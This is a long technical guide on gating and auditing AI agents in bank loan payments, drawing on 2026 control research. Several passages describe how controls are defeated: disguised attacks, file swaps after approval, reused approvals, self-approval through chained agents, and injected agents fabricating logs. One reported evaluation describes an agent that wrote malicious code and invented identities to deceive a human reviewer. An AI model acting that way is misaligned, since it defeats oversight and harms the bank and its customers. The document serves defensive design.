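A gate usually judges one call at a time, but a loan needs a series of calls, and each of them can pass while the loan still turns out wrong. One reason is that small error rates add up. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, the share of loans without any error is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

If errors were independent, about 183 out of 1,000 loans would contain at least one, leaving about 82% free of errors. Real errors probably cluster, since a messy file can cause several at once. The share of error-free loans would be 98% if errors clustered completely and 80% if no loan had more than one, so 82% is close to the worst case. A check after each step that caught nine in ten errors would raise the error-free share from 82% to 98%.

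An early error can also distort every later step. Suppose Alder Woodworks has $70,000 a year available to repay its debts. Last year it borrowed $150,000 from another lender, and the agent mistakes the loan deposit for sales. In the table, both loans are assumed to run for five years at 8% interest.

| | True figures | Debt recorded as income |
|---|---|---|
| Cash available in a year | $70,000 | $220,000 |
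| Payments on the existing loan | $36,000 | $0 |
| Payments on the new loan | $61,000 | $61,000 |
| Cash for each dollar of payments | $0.72 | $3.61 |

Alder can't afford the new loan, but it looks very safe in the agent's file because the credit score and price are based on the wrong income. The officer will see a borrower who seems able to repay. The payment will then pass because the payee, account and amount are all correct. Comparing the steps won't reveal the error, because the file is consistent. The bank has to compare the income with a source outside the chain, such as a credit register that lists the other loan.

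Instructions can go wrong in the same way. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) simulated a bank that tells its software to minimise the customer's wait when a fact needs checking. In one version, an error in passing on the instruction reversed the priorities, so the software minimised the bank's effort instead. This changed the choice in 96 of 576 cases, which represent 4 of 32 distinct situations. The software always followed the instruction it received, so a test of whether it obeyed would have found nothing wrong.

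### The loan as a state machine

A state machine lists the stages a case can be in and the moves allowed between them. For Alder's loan, the gate stores the current stage and requires evidence for each move. The last column shows the correct run.

| Move | Tool call | Evidence required | Correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received to identified | Identity lookup | Official records match the borrower, owner and supplier | Alder, Reyes and Corbin match |
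| Identified to screened | Sanctions screen | "No match" for all three | Three results at 10:02 |
| Screened to scored | Small-business score | The approved version, with income confirmed by an outside source | Within the lending range |
| Scored to priced | Loan pricing | The amount in the signed application and the score from this case | 250,000 dollars at 8% |
| Priced to approved | Approval request | An officer whose limit covers the amount approves the exact terms, payee and account | Approval at 14:30 by an officer with a 500,000 dollar limit |
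| Approved to paid | Supplier payment | An unused, unexpired approval that matches the payment, and a fresh check of facts that may have changed | 250,000 dollars to Corbin, account ending 4410, at 14:32 |

After the payment, the gate marks the approval as used. No move from the "paid" stage leads to another payment, so the gate would refuse a second request.

**A skipped sanctions screen.** In the second run, the agent screens Alder and Reyes but not Corbin, then requests the credit score. The case is still at the "identified" stage because the next stage requires all three screening results. The gate blocks the request and returns a message that Corbin's result is missing. The agent screens Corbin and continues, having made one extra call. A check at the payment would also have caught the omission, but only after the officer had spent time on the loan.

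**A changed amount.** In the third run, everything goes well up to and including the officer's approval of 250,000 dollars. Corbin then adds 10,000 dollars for installation, and the agent submits a payment of 260,000. This is within the officer's limit, so a gate that checked only whether someone with enough authority had approved would allow it. This gate also checks the approved amount, so it blocks the payment.

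The case then has to return to "scored", because the price and the approval depend on the size of the loan. The identity, sanctions and credit score results remain valid, since the loan's size doesn't affect them. Reyes signs an amended application, the agent gets a new price, and the officer decides again.

*Sapien* (2026) presents a policy engine that enforces the order of calls and the links between them. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", its example policy makes the agent read the list of invoices first, allows only Acme as payee, and compares the payment with the amount the agent read. This stops the agent from paying an invented amount. But if a fraudster had altered the invoice, the altered amount would pass, because it would match what the agent read.

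### Which of these controls have researchers tested?

Four works from 2026 combine several controls for chains of actions, but the amount of evidence they offer varies widely. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a control layer between an agent and a Windows computer. One component plans an action, another judges it, a third executes it and a fourth audits the record. The simulation by Kurz and colleagues is closer to banking, but it contains no language model. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a central decision-maker whose verdicts are enforced through a firm's network, identity, device and data systems. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for deciding which controls an agent needs and illustrates it with a fictional bank.

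| Work | What the researchers tested | Main results | What they didn't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing | 313 cases on one Windows computer | Disguised attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases, down from 98.3%; the system blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks | Banking, or agents that collude |
| Kurz and colleagues | Payment rules in invented cases with fixed inputs | Checks against current facts gave the expected result in all 144 case histories and 624 orderings of events | Language models, bank staff or live payment systems |
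| Tallam | Only the core decision software | Correct authority in 5,000 of 5,000 delegation chains; average decision times of about 5 to 15 microseconds | The whole architecture with a working agent |
| Cuneo and colleagues | Nothing yet | None | Whether the method improves decisions |

Separating the roles accounts for only part of Jing's improvement. Without the operating system's sandbox, which restricts what programs can change, 30.8% of disguised attacks still succeeded. The 7.7% figure is also partly based on a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks on the real system, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect, but they weren't the attacks the model had predicted.

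Kurz and colleagues' perfect scores show that their software implements its rules correctly. But the software and the expected answers came from the same specification, so the test couldn't reveal a rule missing from both. Tallam's result is similar because it comes from comparing the software with its own formal definition. Neither result measures how many wrong payments a bank would prevent by using the software.

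### Separate identities for maker and checker

Maker-checker needs at least two identities, so the gate records who prepared the payment and who approved it, and refuses the payment if they are the same. The rule also has to cover edits. If the credit officer corrects an account number, she becomes the payment's maker, and a second officer has to approve it.

*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, applies the same principle to software. No party both writes and runs a program, and the approval between those steps specifies the program's exact contents. An agent can pass permissions to agents it creates but can never issue them to itself.

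To test whether one agent can be the maker and another the checker, *AuthorityLens* (2026) counts how many parties must act together to produce a result. It distinguishes authority replication, where either agent can make a payment alone, from authority separation, where a payment needs both agents. When the researchers added a model reviewer to a system that used Gemini, the system could do the same things as before, but more parties had to take part.

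For the Alder payment, the count depends on details that a diagram with two boxes would hide.

| Arrangement | Who can cause a wrong payment alone? |
|---|---|
| Both agents use the same login | Either agent |
| The maker starts the checker and writes its instructions | The maker |
| Each agent has its own login, but one administrator can change both | The administrator |
| Different people administer the agents, but the checker sees only the maker's summary | The maker, by giving a false summary |
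| Different people administer the agents, and the checker reads the bank's records itself | Nobody, unless someone controls those records |

In the first four arrangements, agents can end up approving their own requests despite the separation. Jing cites an industry analysis which warns that agents, unlike people, can do this by routing requests through each other. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes an architecture in which parts other than the agent under review must confirm the facts that decide the case. Changing the rules would require two different human identities.

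Tallam's treatment of delegation closes one route to self-approval. If $K_i$ is the set of actions that party $i$ in a chain may take, the last agent's authority is

$$K^* = K_0 \cap K_1 \cap \dots \cap K_n.$$

The agent can take only the actions that everyone in the chain may take. If the maker can't approve loans, no agent it starts can approve them either. An agent that acts for one customer can't reach another customer's account. But this rule doesn't help if an administrator starts both agents, or if the bank has given the maker approval rights it doesn't need.

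Asking for approval offers no protection when an agent grants its own requests. Jing told three models to seek approval before any dangerous action. The main measure counts a request for approval as permission, assuming the agent grants its own request. By this measure, Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56, and GPT-6 Astra all 59. The models did ask in many cases, and a separate approver might have refused.

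Even a properly separated checker can make the same mistakes as the maker, because different language models often share errors. Counting the parties who could stop a payment doesn't measure how often they would notice that it was wrong.

### Approvals that fit only one action

An approval should cover everything that would matter to the person who gives it. In the fictional bank described by Cuneo and colleagues, the customer's approval fixes the account, payee, amount, currency and date. The customer reads these details in the bank's own interface, so a misleading message from the agent can't replace them. Kurz and colleagues also tie the approval to the versions of the policy, the evidence and the agent's configuration. If the bank changes the agent's model or instructions before the payment is made, someone has to approve it again.

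Jing found that an early version of the control layer checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace its contents. In a live test of seven such changes, two deleted a decoy file. After Jing fixed the software to compare the file's contents, none of the seven ran. Across 31 attacks on approvals, checking the contents just before execution raised the number blocked from 19 to 28. For a bank, this means the approval must match the instruction the payment system will receive, because the summary on the officer's screen could differ from it.

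The other failure was that an approval could be used twice. The software blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and 100% after Jing made approvals single-use. The fault was hard to see because the first use was legitimate and the log looked normal. Tests, not design reviews, uncovered all four defects that Jing reports. A bank should therefore try to submit the same approved payment twice in a test system, then try again with a different amount.

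Banks in the European Union already use approvals of this kind. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, when a customer authenticates a remote electronic payment, the authentication code is normally valid only for that amount and payee. This rule, known as dynamic linking, applies to customers who authorise their own payments, so it wouldn't govern the credit officer's decision on Alder's loan, but it shows that banks can tie approvals to exact payments on a large scale. It can't protect a customer who has been tricked into approving the fraudster as payee.

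A bank that uses exact approvals must still decide which actions need one. If its policy requires approval for the tool called "supplier payment", the agent might send the same money with a refund tool. Tallam therefore ties the requirement to the effect of the action, such as paying out money, whichever tool the agent uses. The bank can combine this broad rule with an exact approval for each payment.

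### A fresh check before the money moves

A payment that was right when the officer approved it can be wrong an hour later. The bank may have placed a fraud hold on the case, Corbin may have appeared on a new sanctions list, or the officer may have lost the authority to approve. The gate should look up these facts again just before it releases the payment.

Kurz and colleagues simulated what happens without this step. In their basic case, the bank assesses a payment at time 0 and commits to it at time 10. They created 144 histories in which something might change, such as the mandate, the evidence or the available funds. Under the rules, the bank should have released 21 payments and blocked 123. Software that relied on the earlier facts released 23 of the 123 and blocked one legitimate payment. Software that checked the current facts made no errors.

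The 23 errors show that even a perfect first assessment isn't enough. They don't mean that 19% of such payments would go wrong at a real bank, because the researchers chose the changes to test the rules. The order of events also matters. The gate must block a payment if the bank withdrew permission even one second earlier. If the withdrawal comes a second after the payment, the payment was valid, and getting the money back is a separate problem.

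### Limits on the total

Suppose an agent may pay 100,000 dollars a day without approval. Two payments of 60,000 dollars each pass a check on single payments, but together they exceed the limit. A running total solves this if the payments come one after the other. With two agents at work, it can still fail:

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a total of 0 | | 0 |
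| 2 | | Reads a total of 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Pays 60,000 | | 60,000 |
| 4 | | Pays 60,000 | 120,000 |

To prevent this, the gate must check the total and reserve the money in a single step that no other payment can interrupt. Agent B would then read a total of 60,000 dollars and have to stop or escalate.

Kurz and colleagues simulated the same problem with two payments of 40 units and a limit of either 70 or 100. They tried 624 orderings of checks, payments and other events. Software that reused an earlier check of the budget accepted the wrong payments in 188 orderings. The number was 362 for software that reused all of its earlier checks and zero for software that checked again at the moment of payment. In 56 orderings, the total still exceeded the limit because the bank lowered the limit after the payments. No check made before a payment can prevent that, so someone has to deal with the excess.

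With the single step, payments may have to wait for each other. Kurz and colleagues didn't measure this delay. A bank could avoid it by giving each agent a separate budget of 50,000 dollars, but then neither agent could make a legitimate payment of 60,000 dollars, even on a day when the other paid nothing.

The total is also only as accurate as the log it is calculated from. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs the loss was 31.32%. Making the programs take turns ended the losses, but each entry took about 4.5 times as long. If a bank calculated its total from a log that lost a tenth of the payments, the agents could overspend while the total still appeared to be within the limit.

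The bank also has to decide what to add up. A daily total wouldn't stop an agent from splitting Alder's 250,000 dollars into three payments on three days, each below a branch officer's limit of 100,000, but a total for the loan would. To deal with split refunds, Tallam would require approval for every action that pays out value. That is safe, but it would send even a five-dollar refund to a person. A running total for each customer and each loan would catch the splitting with far fewer approval requests.

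### Steps that the bank can't undo

An agent can correct a wrong price by running the pricing model again, but it can't take back money that Corbin, or a fraudster, has withdrawn. Tallam sorts actions by whether the firm can reverse them fully, partly or not at all. In the banking example, an executed transfer is irreversible, so a person has to approve it before it runs. The bank should also put irreversible steps last where possible. The state machine for Alder's loan does this, so any earlier step could be wrong without money leaving the bank.

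A hold adds time between approval and payment. It helps only if someone can use the time. Kurz and colleagues express this as a simple condition, which for a hold can be written as

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{notify}} + t_{\text{assess}} + t_{\text{stop}} \le t_{\text{hold}}.$$

If a bank needs 20 minutes to detect a suspicious payment, 10 to reach the right employee, 30 to assess the case and 5 to stop the payment, a one-hour hold is too short.

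Every hold also needs an owner and a deadline, or the customer may wait indefinitely. When the deadline passes, the case should go to someone else, and the payment should not be approved by default. Jing's system likewise treats an unanswered request as a refusal.

The payment system may also fail to respond after the agent submits a payment. If the agent tries again, Corbin could receive 500,000 dollars. In the design by Cuneo and colleagues, a timeout after the bank has committed to the payment leads to reconciliation, which means comparing the bank's records with the payment system's to find out what happened. Kurz and colleagues also keep the money reserved until the result is known. A single-use approval helps because the agent can't use it for a second attempt. If the first payment never arrived, the bank can resend it under the same identification number, provided the payment system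 recognises duplicates.

Recovering a wrong payment is a new action that needs its own authorization. If the bank pays the wrong supplier, the agent shouldn't debit that supplier's account without that authorization. The history should show both the original payment and the correction.

### When two sound rules block each other

Together, these controls can stop payments that should go through. In a joint deadlock, two rules each block what the other needs, as when the call-back to Corbin and the officer's approval each had to come before the other. The rule checks by Yu and colleagues don't detect this kind of loop.

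A bank can find such loops with a short program:

1. For each action, list the facts it needs and the facts it creates. For example, pricing needs a score and creates a price.
2. Start with the facts in a legitimate application.
3. Run every action whose needs are met, and add the facts it creates.
4. Repeat until no action adds anything new.
5. If "paid" isn't among the facts, the rules block this type of case.

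If an application doesn't include Corbin's account number, the program would establish identity, sanctions, score and price, then stop, because the approval and the call-back each require the other to happen first. Letting staff call Corbin as soon as the sanctions screen is clear fixes this.

The program has to run on every type of case. If the account number is in the application and the bank waives the call-back for such cases, the payment goes through and the test doesn't reveal the loop. The bank should also test loans with new suppliers, guarantors or changed amounts, and loans large enough to need several approvals.

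Expiry dates can cause a deadlock that this program misses, because it assumes that a fact stays true once established. Suppose a large loan takes three days to approve, a sanctions screen is valid for 24 hours, and any new evidence cancels the approval. By the time the approval arrives, the screen has expired. The agent screens everyone again, which creates new evidence and cancels the approval. The bank can never pay out the loan, even though each rule has a good purpose.

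To find this kind of loop, the test must also simulate time and let facts expire. This is feasible here because seven true-or-false facts have only 128 combinations, though expiry times add more. The test should confirm that payment remains possible from every stage a legitimate case can reach.

The bank can fix the problem in the example by cancelling the approval only if the new screening result is different. Kurz and colleagues make a similar choice for shared budgets, which they check again at payment but keep separate from the evidence that the approval depends on. Otherwise, every payment to another customer could cancel the officer's approval of Alder's loan.

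A low violation rate doesn't rule out a deadlock. Kurz and colleagues recommend also recording how many cases remain unresolved and how long customers wait for a decision. If loans to new suppliers suddenly stop reaching the "paid" stage, the bank should check its rules for a loop before assuming the agent is at fault.

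## Which cases should still go to a person, and what record is kept?

A registry, a gate, a model checker and a credit officer can each produce a verdict on Alder's payment, and the bank has to combine these into one decision. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for this, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS produced the 22-page white paper with eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa (Boksic, 2026, *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*). Boksic's account is detailed, but it comes from the blog of Treblle, a company that sells software for recording the data SAFR relies on.

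In SAFR, the agent submits each proposed action in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that handle it:

1. **Agent identity** matches the agent with an entry in the firm's register of agents, before any other check.
2. **The controls repository** is the firm's rulebook. It holds rules from regulation, company policy, product terms and customers' mandates.
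3. **The disposition engine** compares the action with the relevant rules and picks one of four outcomes.
4. **The audit log** records every decision in a form that reveals tampering.

| Outcome | What happens | Example from Alder's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The call doesn't run | A payment to Corbin after it appears on a sanctions list |
| Escalate | The call waits for a person | A payment of 250,000 dollars to an account that nobody has confirmed |
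| Auto-execute | The call runs at once | The small-business score for Alder |
| Observe | The call runs, and the software flags it for monitoring | A sixth lookup of Reyes's identity records in an hour |

The first three outcomes are the same as an ordinary gate's. "Observe" is useful for odd but harmless calls, which would otherwise take up a reviewer's time. It's unsuitable for a large payment, because the money will have left before anyone reviews the call.

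According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated prompt injection could lead an agent to fabricate a consistent history in its envelope. The bank therefore needs its own record of the agent's calls. Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR. In the native version, the agent produces a governance record before each action. In the gateway version, separate software intercepts an existing agent's outgoing requests. The gateway is probably safer for checking amounts and account numbers, because it works on the actual request.

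SAFR's checkpoint acts before a call runs. Besanson (2026) proposes SARC, an architecture that also has later checks. The bank declares each constraint once, including its source, its test and the response to a violation. Software turns these declarations into a gate before the action, a monitor during it, an auditor after it, and a router for escalations. The later checks could find errors that appear only in the result, such as a payment that arrives twice.

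SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate either. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, which is commentary rather than MAS policy, nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. It bases this forecast on MAS's earlier voluntary AI frameworks, which now influence MAS's supervision.

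The white paper's case studies come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS's announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), describes their benefits, such as more efficient payments and faster compliance reviews. It gives no violation rates, false refusals or comparison with the firms' previous controls, so it is evidence that firms have found uses for the design, but not that it prevents errors. JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that many practices for governing agents are still at an early stage and that firms don't yet apply them uniformly.

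### What should trigger an escalation?

Boksic lists five factors that SAFR's disposition engine uses: reversibility, financial materiality, severity of customer impact, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty. They resemble the OCC's factors for sorting AI systems into risk tiers, but the engine applies them to individual actions. Two more criteria follow from the checks themselves: whether a required fact is missing and whether two checks disagree.

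| Criterion | What the gate can test | A call that might go to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The amount, and the running total for the customer | A supplier payment of 250,000 dollars |
| Reversibility | Whether the bank can undo the action by itself | A transfer to another bank |
| Effect on a customer | Whether the call refuses, closes or restricts a service | The closure of Alder's overdraft |
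| Novelty | Whether the bank has seen this payee, account or pattern before | A first payment to a new account |
| Missing evidence | Whether every required fact is on record | A payment to Corbin without a call-back |
| Conflict between checks | Whether two verdicts or scores differ | A loan that passes every rule, although the model checker finds that Reyes hasn't agreed to the terms |

The amount of money involved is, on its own, a poor guide to which cases should go to a person. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* recounts how a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking software didn't check who was allowed to cancel a place, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and then couldn't restore it. Little money was at stake, but the action was irreversible and harmed someone else. A good gate would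 have refused it outright, since the man had no right to cancel another member's place.

Many failed checks don't need a person. If Corbin matches a sanctions list, the gate should refuse the payment, because a credit officer can't waive sanctions law. If the agent hasn't screened Corbin, the gate should return the call so the agent can do so. Escalation makes sense when a person can find or judge something that the software can't, such as who owns an unconfirmed account. Albu gives the example of money-laundering investigations, where an agent might handle most cases and escalate the complex or ambiguous ones to an analyst.

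Novelty is a difficult criterion to use at first. Boksic points out that a firm can detect an anomaly only if it knows what normal activity looks like. A new agent has no history, so the bank should expect many escalations in the agent's first weeks or rely more on the other criteria.

### Why not ask the agent how sure it is?

An agent's stated confidence is a weak criterion for escalation because it depends on the same evidence and reasoning as the action. Escalating any action below, say, 90% confidence would be a simpler rule, but it could miss the forged invoice, since an agent that takes the invoice for a real one has no reason to doubt the account ending 9071.

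Asking the agent several times and treating agreement as confidence does not help much either. In Rupawalla's simulated bank, recent models charged a customer's fees twice in most attempts, so agreement would have made the wrong answer look reliable. This evidence is indirect because it concerns repeated answers, not the confidence that agents state.

An agent's statements can also be deliberately misleading. SC Media reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 safety-evaluation runs. In the most serious one, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. An agent that does this could also misreport how confident it is.

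Low confidence may still be a useful extra reason to escalate. High confidence should never cancel an escalation that another criterion requires.

### An invented day of 10,000 calls

In the earlier hypothetical, a bank's agents make 10,000 calls a day, and 50 of them are wrong. The bank now adds a gate that refuses 35 of the wrong calls and, for simplicity, no correct ones. The gate also escalates the 200 remaining calls with more than 20,000 dollars at stake. Of these, 10 are wrong, and reviewers catch 8. The 2 they miss and the 5 wrong calls that run without review leave 7 errors a day. At five minutes each, the 200 reviews take about 17 hours.

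The bank can change this result by moving the threshold. The table assumes that reviewers always catch 80% of the errors in the calls they review.

| Escalate calls above | Calls reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 dollars | 50 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 4 hours |
| 20,000 dollars | 200 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 17 hours |
| 2,000 dollars | 1,000 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 83 hours |

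Lowering the threshold from 100,000 to 20,000 dollars catches four more errors for 12.5 more hours of work, or about three hours per error. Lowering it again to 2,000 dollars also catches four more, but takes another 67 hours, or about 17 hours per error. At a wage of 60 dollars an hour, that is roughly 1,000 dollars per error. Since each of these errors involves 2,000 to 20,000 dollars, the extra reviews might be worthwhile for payments the bank can't recover, but would be hard to justify for errors it can easily reverse.

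The constant catch rate probably makes the lowest threshold look too good. At 20,000 dollars, one escalated call in 20 is wrong, but at 2,000 dollars it's one in 67. As Anthropic's experiment suggested, people may become less careful after many harmless requests. If $h$ is the number of errors among the escalated calls and $c$ is the share that reviewers catch, then

$$\text{errors remaining} = 50 - 35 - c\,h.$$

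With the lowest threshold, $h$ is 15. If $c$ falls to 53%, 7 errors remain, the same number as with the middle threshold, for five times the work. Below 53%, more errors remain than with the middle threshold, even though the bank has hired more reviewers.

Reviewers also refuse some of the legitimate calls escalated to them. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 14% of legitimate requests with the best screen. At that rate, the bank's reviewers would wrongly refuse 27 calls a day with the middle threshold and about 140 with the lowest.

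Improving the gate may cost less than adding reviewers. If one new rule stopped three of the five errors that now run without review, the number remaining would fall from 7 to 4 with no extra review time. The bank could find such a rule by studying the errors it discovers after they have run.

### A record that an outsider can check

An examiner or a court may ask a year later why the bank delayed a payment. The investigator should be able to answer from the log, without relying on the agent's explanation or an employee's memory. For the payment based on the forged invoice, the log might contain the following.

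| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent's identity and version, and its exact request to pay Corbin Machinery 250,000 dollars at the account ending 9071 |
| Facts | An application with no account number, a "no match" for Corbin, an approval by an officer with a 500,000 dollar limit, and no call-back record, each with its source and the time of the lookup |
| Rule version | Supplier payment rules, version 7 |
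| Verdict | Escalated at 11:05 because rule R5 failed |
| Approver | A named payments employee, who phoned Corbin on a number from the bank's records, heard an account number ending 4410, and refused the payment at 11:40 |

The log has to store the facts as they were at 11:05. If it only links to the application, and Reyes later adds Corbin's real account number, an investigator will find a complete application and wonder why R5 failed. Khatchadourian (2026) notes in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a digital fingerprint can show that a value has changed, but explaining the change requires the original content. The log also has to show whether a search found no call-back or the search itself failed.

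Boksic reports that SAFR's log includes the mandate and the time spent at each stage. Those times can show whether a reviewer took five minutes or five seconds. Storing what the reviewer's screen displayed is also worthwhile, because a reviewer who never saw the account number can't have checked it.

For an approved payment, the log should hold the bound approval itself so an investigator can compare it with the payment line by line. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are adopting such approvals and keeping them outside the agent.

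The agent must not be able to write or edit the log. A common way to reveal later changes is to give every entry a number and a fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. The bank also has to limit who can read the log, since it contains customers' financial details.

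### Replaying the gate and rerunning the agent

An investigator with the proposal, the facts and the right version of the rules can run the gate again and get the same verdict. The facts must include the time of the original decision, because approvals and screenings expire. If the replay allows a payment that the log lists as escalated, either the log is incomplete or the gate used different rules from those recorded. A deterministic gate needs so little computing time that the bank could replay all 10,000 calls every night and investigate any mismatch.

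A model checker or an agent may produce a different result when it is run again, so the bank has to keep the full input and output of both. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls the real tools and their data may have changed, from a controlled replay, in which the agent works with frozen data. Storing only the tools' earlier responses isn't enough for a replay, because the agent may make a call that it didn't make the first time.

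Khatchadourian, of IBM, measured how consistently agents behave in 2,957 runs of two synthetic tasks, each with 50 cases. In compliance triage, the agent investigates a transaction alert and decides whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. It has tools for a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score. In data repair, the agent examines a faulty record and chooses to fix, escalate or quarantine it. Models on local computers ran each case eight times, and models hosted by their providers ran each three times.

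The table shows the share of cases in which all runs agreed. "Same tools" means the same tool names in the same order.

| Model | Runs per case | Triage: same decision | Triage: same tools | Data repair: same decision | Data repair: same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
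| Gemini Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% | 20% |

Gemini Pro's results cover 44 cases, and Claude Opus 4's data-repair results cover 25. The study's twelfth configuration, a Granite model in the triage task, was fully consistent across repeated runs but never called a tool.

These figures measure consistency and not accuracy. A model that makes the same wrong decision eight times scores 100%. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may behave differently. The number of runs matters too. If a model gives its usual answer with probability 0.9 and one other answer the rest of the time, the chance that $k$ independent runs all agree is

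$$0.9^k + 0.1^k,$$

which is 73% for three runs but only 43% for eight. The local models therefore faced a harder test than the hosted ones.

A different order of calls may be harmless. In triage, Claude Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools in every run of all 50 cases, so only the order or the number of repetitions changed. In data repair, the set of tools changed between runs in 44% of cases. In one of these cases, which involved a trade with a negative price, the agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool that escalates the case to a person only in the first. Comparing only the final decisions would have missed this difference.

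The opposite also happened in three triage cases, where GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order but didn't always reach the same decision. An examiner therefore needs the original log to find out what an agent did, because a rerun may only show what it could do.

The study's logs had flaws that a bank should avoid. When the software couldn't read a decision in the model's output, it recorded a default, such as "investigate", and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. Some of the agreement may therefore come from these defaults. When a decision changed between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool results empty, so the evidence was missing where it would have been most useful. The logs also list a randomness setting of zero for the Claude models, although the software never sent that setting. A bank should log what its software actually sends and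 keep the record of every attempt unchanged.

### Testing the controls in use

Tests before launch can't show how well the controls will work on new kinds of requests or after reviewers have settled into a routine. The bank can keep measuring all the controls, including its reviewers, by planting errors, as long as a final block stops any planted payment from going out. It should record which control catches each planted error, because the overall catch rate can look good when a strong gate stops most errors, even if reviewers rarely catch any.

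A gate that stops all 100 planted errors of one type may still miss later errors of that type. If its true miss rate were 3%, it would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 100, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. The bank would need about 300 planted errors without a miss to be similarly confident that the rate is below 1%.

Planted errors cover only the mistakes that the bank's staff have thought of. To find others, someone has to examine calls that ran without review. In the invented day, 5 of the 9,765 unreviewed calls were wrong, so a random daily sample of 200 would find only about one error every ten days. Customer complaints and comparisons between payments and invoices will probably find more.

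To find false refusals, staff can check a sample of blocked calls and count the mistaken blocks separately for each rule. An average across all rules could hide a bad one, such as the baggage gate in the airline test by Reddy and colleagues.

The bank can also use reviewers' decisions to improve its automated checks. If reviewers often correct the loan amount to match the application, the gate should compare the two amounts itself. If they approve nearly every call that a rule escalates but still catch most planted errors, the rule is probably too broad and the bank can narrow it.

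Khatchadourian suggests testing how agents respond to restarts, outdated data, missing fields and changed numbers. The bank should decide beforehand which results ought to stay the same. A restart shouldn't affect whether Alder gets a loan, but a change in its income might.

The bank should run similar tests on the gate, in a copy of the system that can't move real money. Staff can disconnect the loan database, stop the log, or crash the gate in the middle of a payment. In each case, no payment should go out without a complete check, and someone should receive an alert. A broken log is easy to overlook because the gate's verdicts can still be correct, but if payments continue without a log, nobody can reconstruct the decisions later.

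The bank also needs to test the return to normal after an outage. If the 10,000 calls are spread evenly over an eight-hour day, a two-hour outage leaves 2,500 waiting. By the time the gate works again, some approvals will have expired, and staff may already have made some of the payments by hand. The gate has to check every waiting call against current records before releasing it, or the bank could pay Corbin twice.
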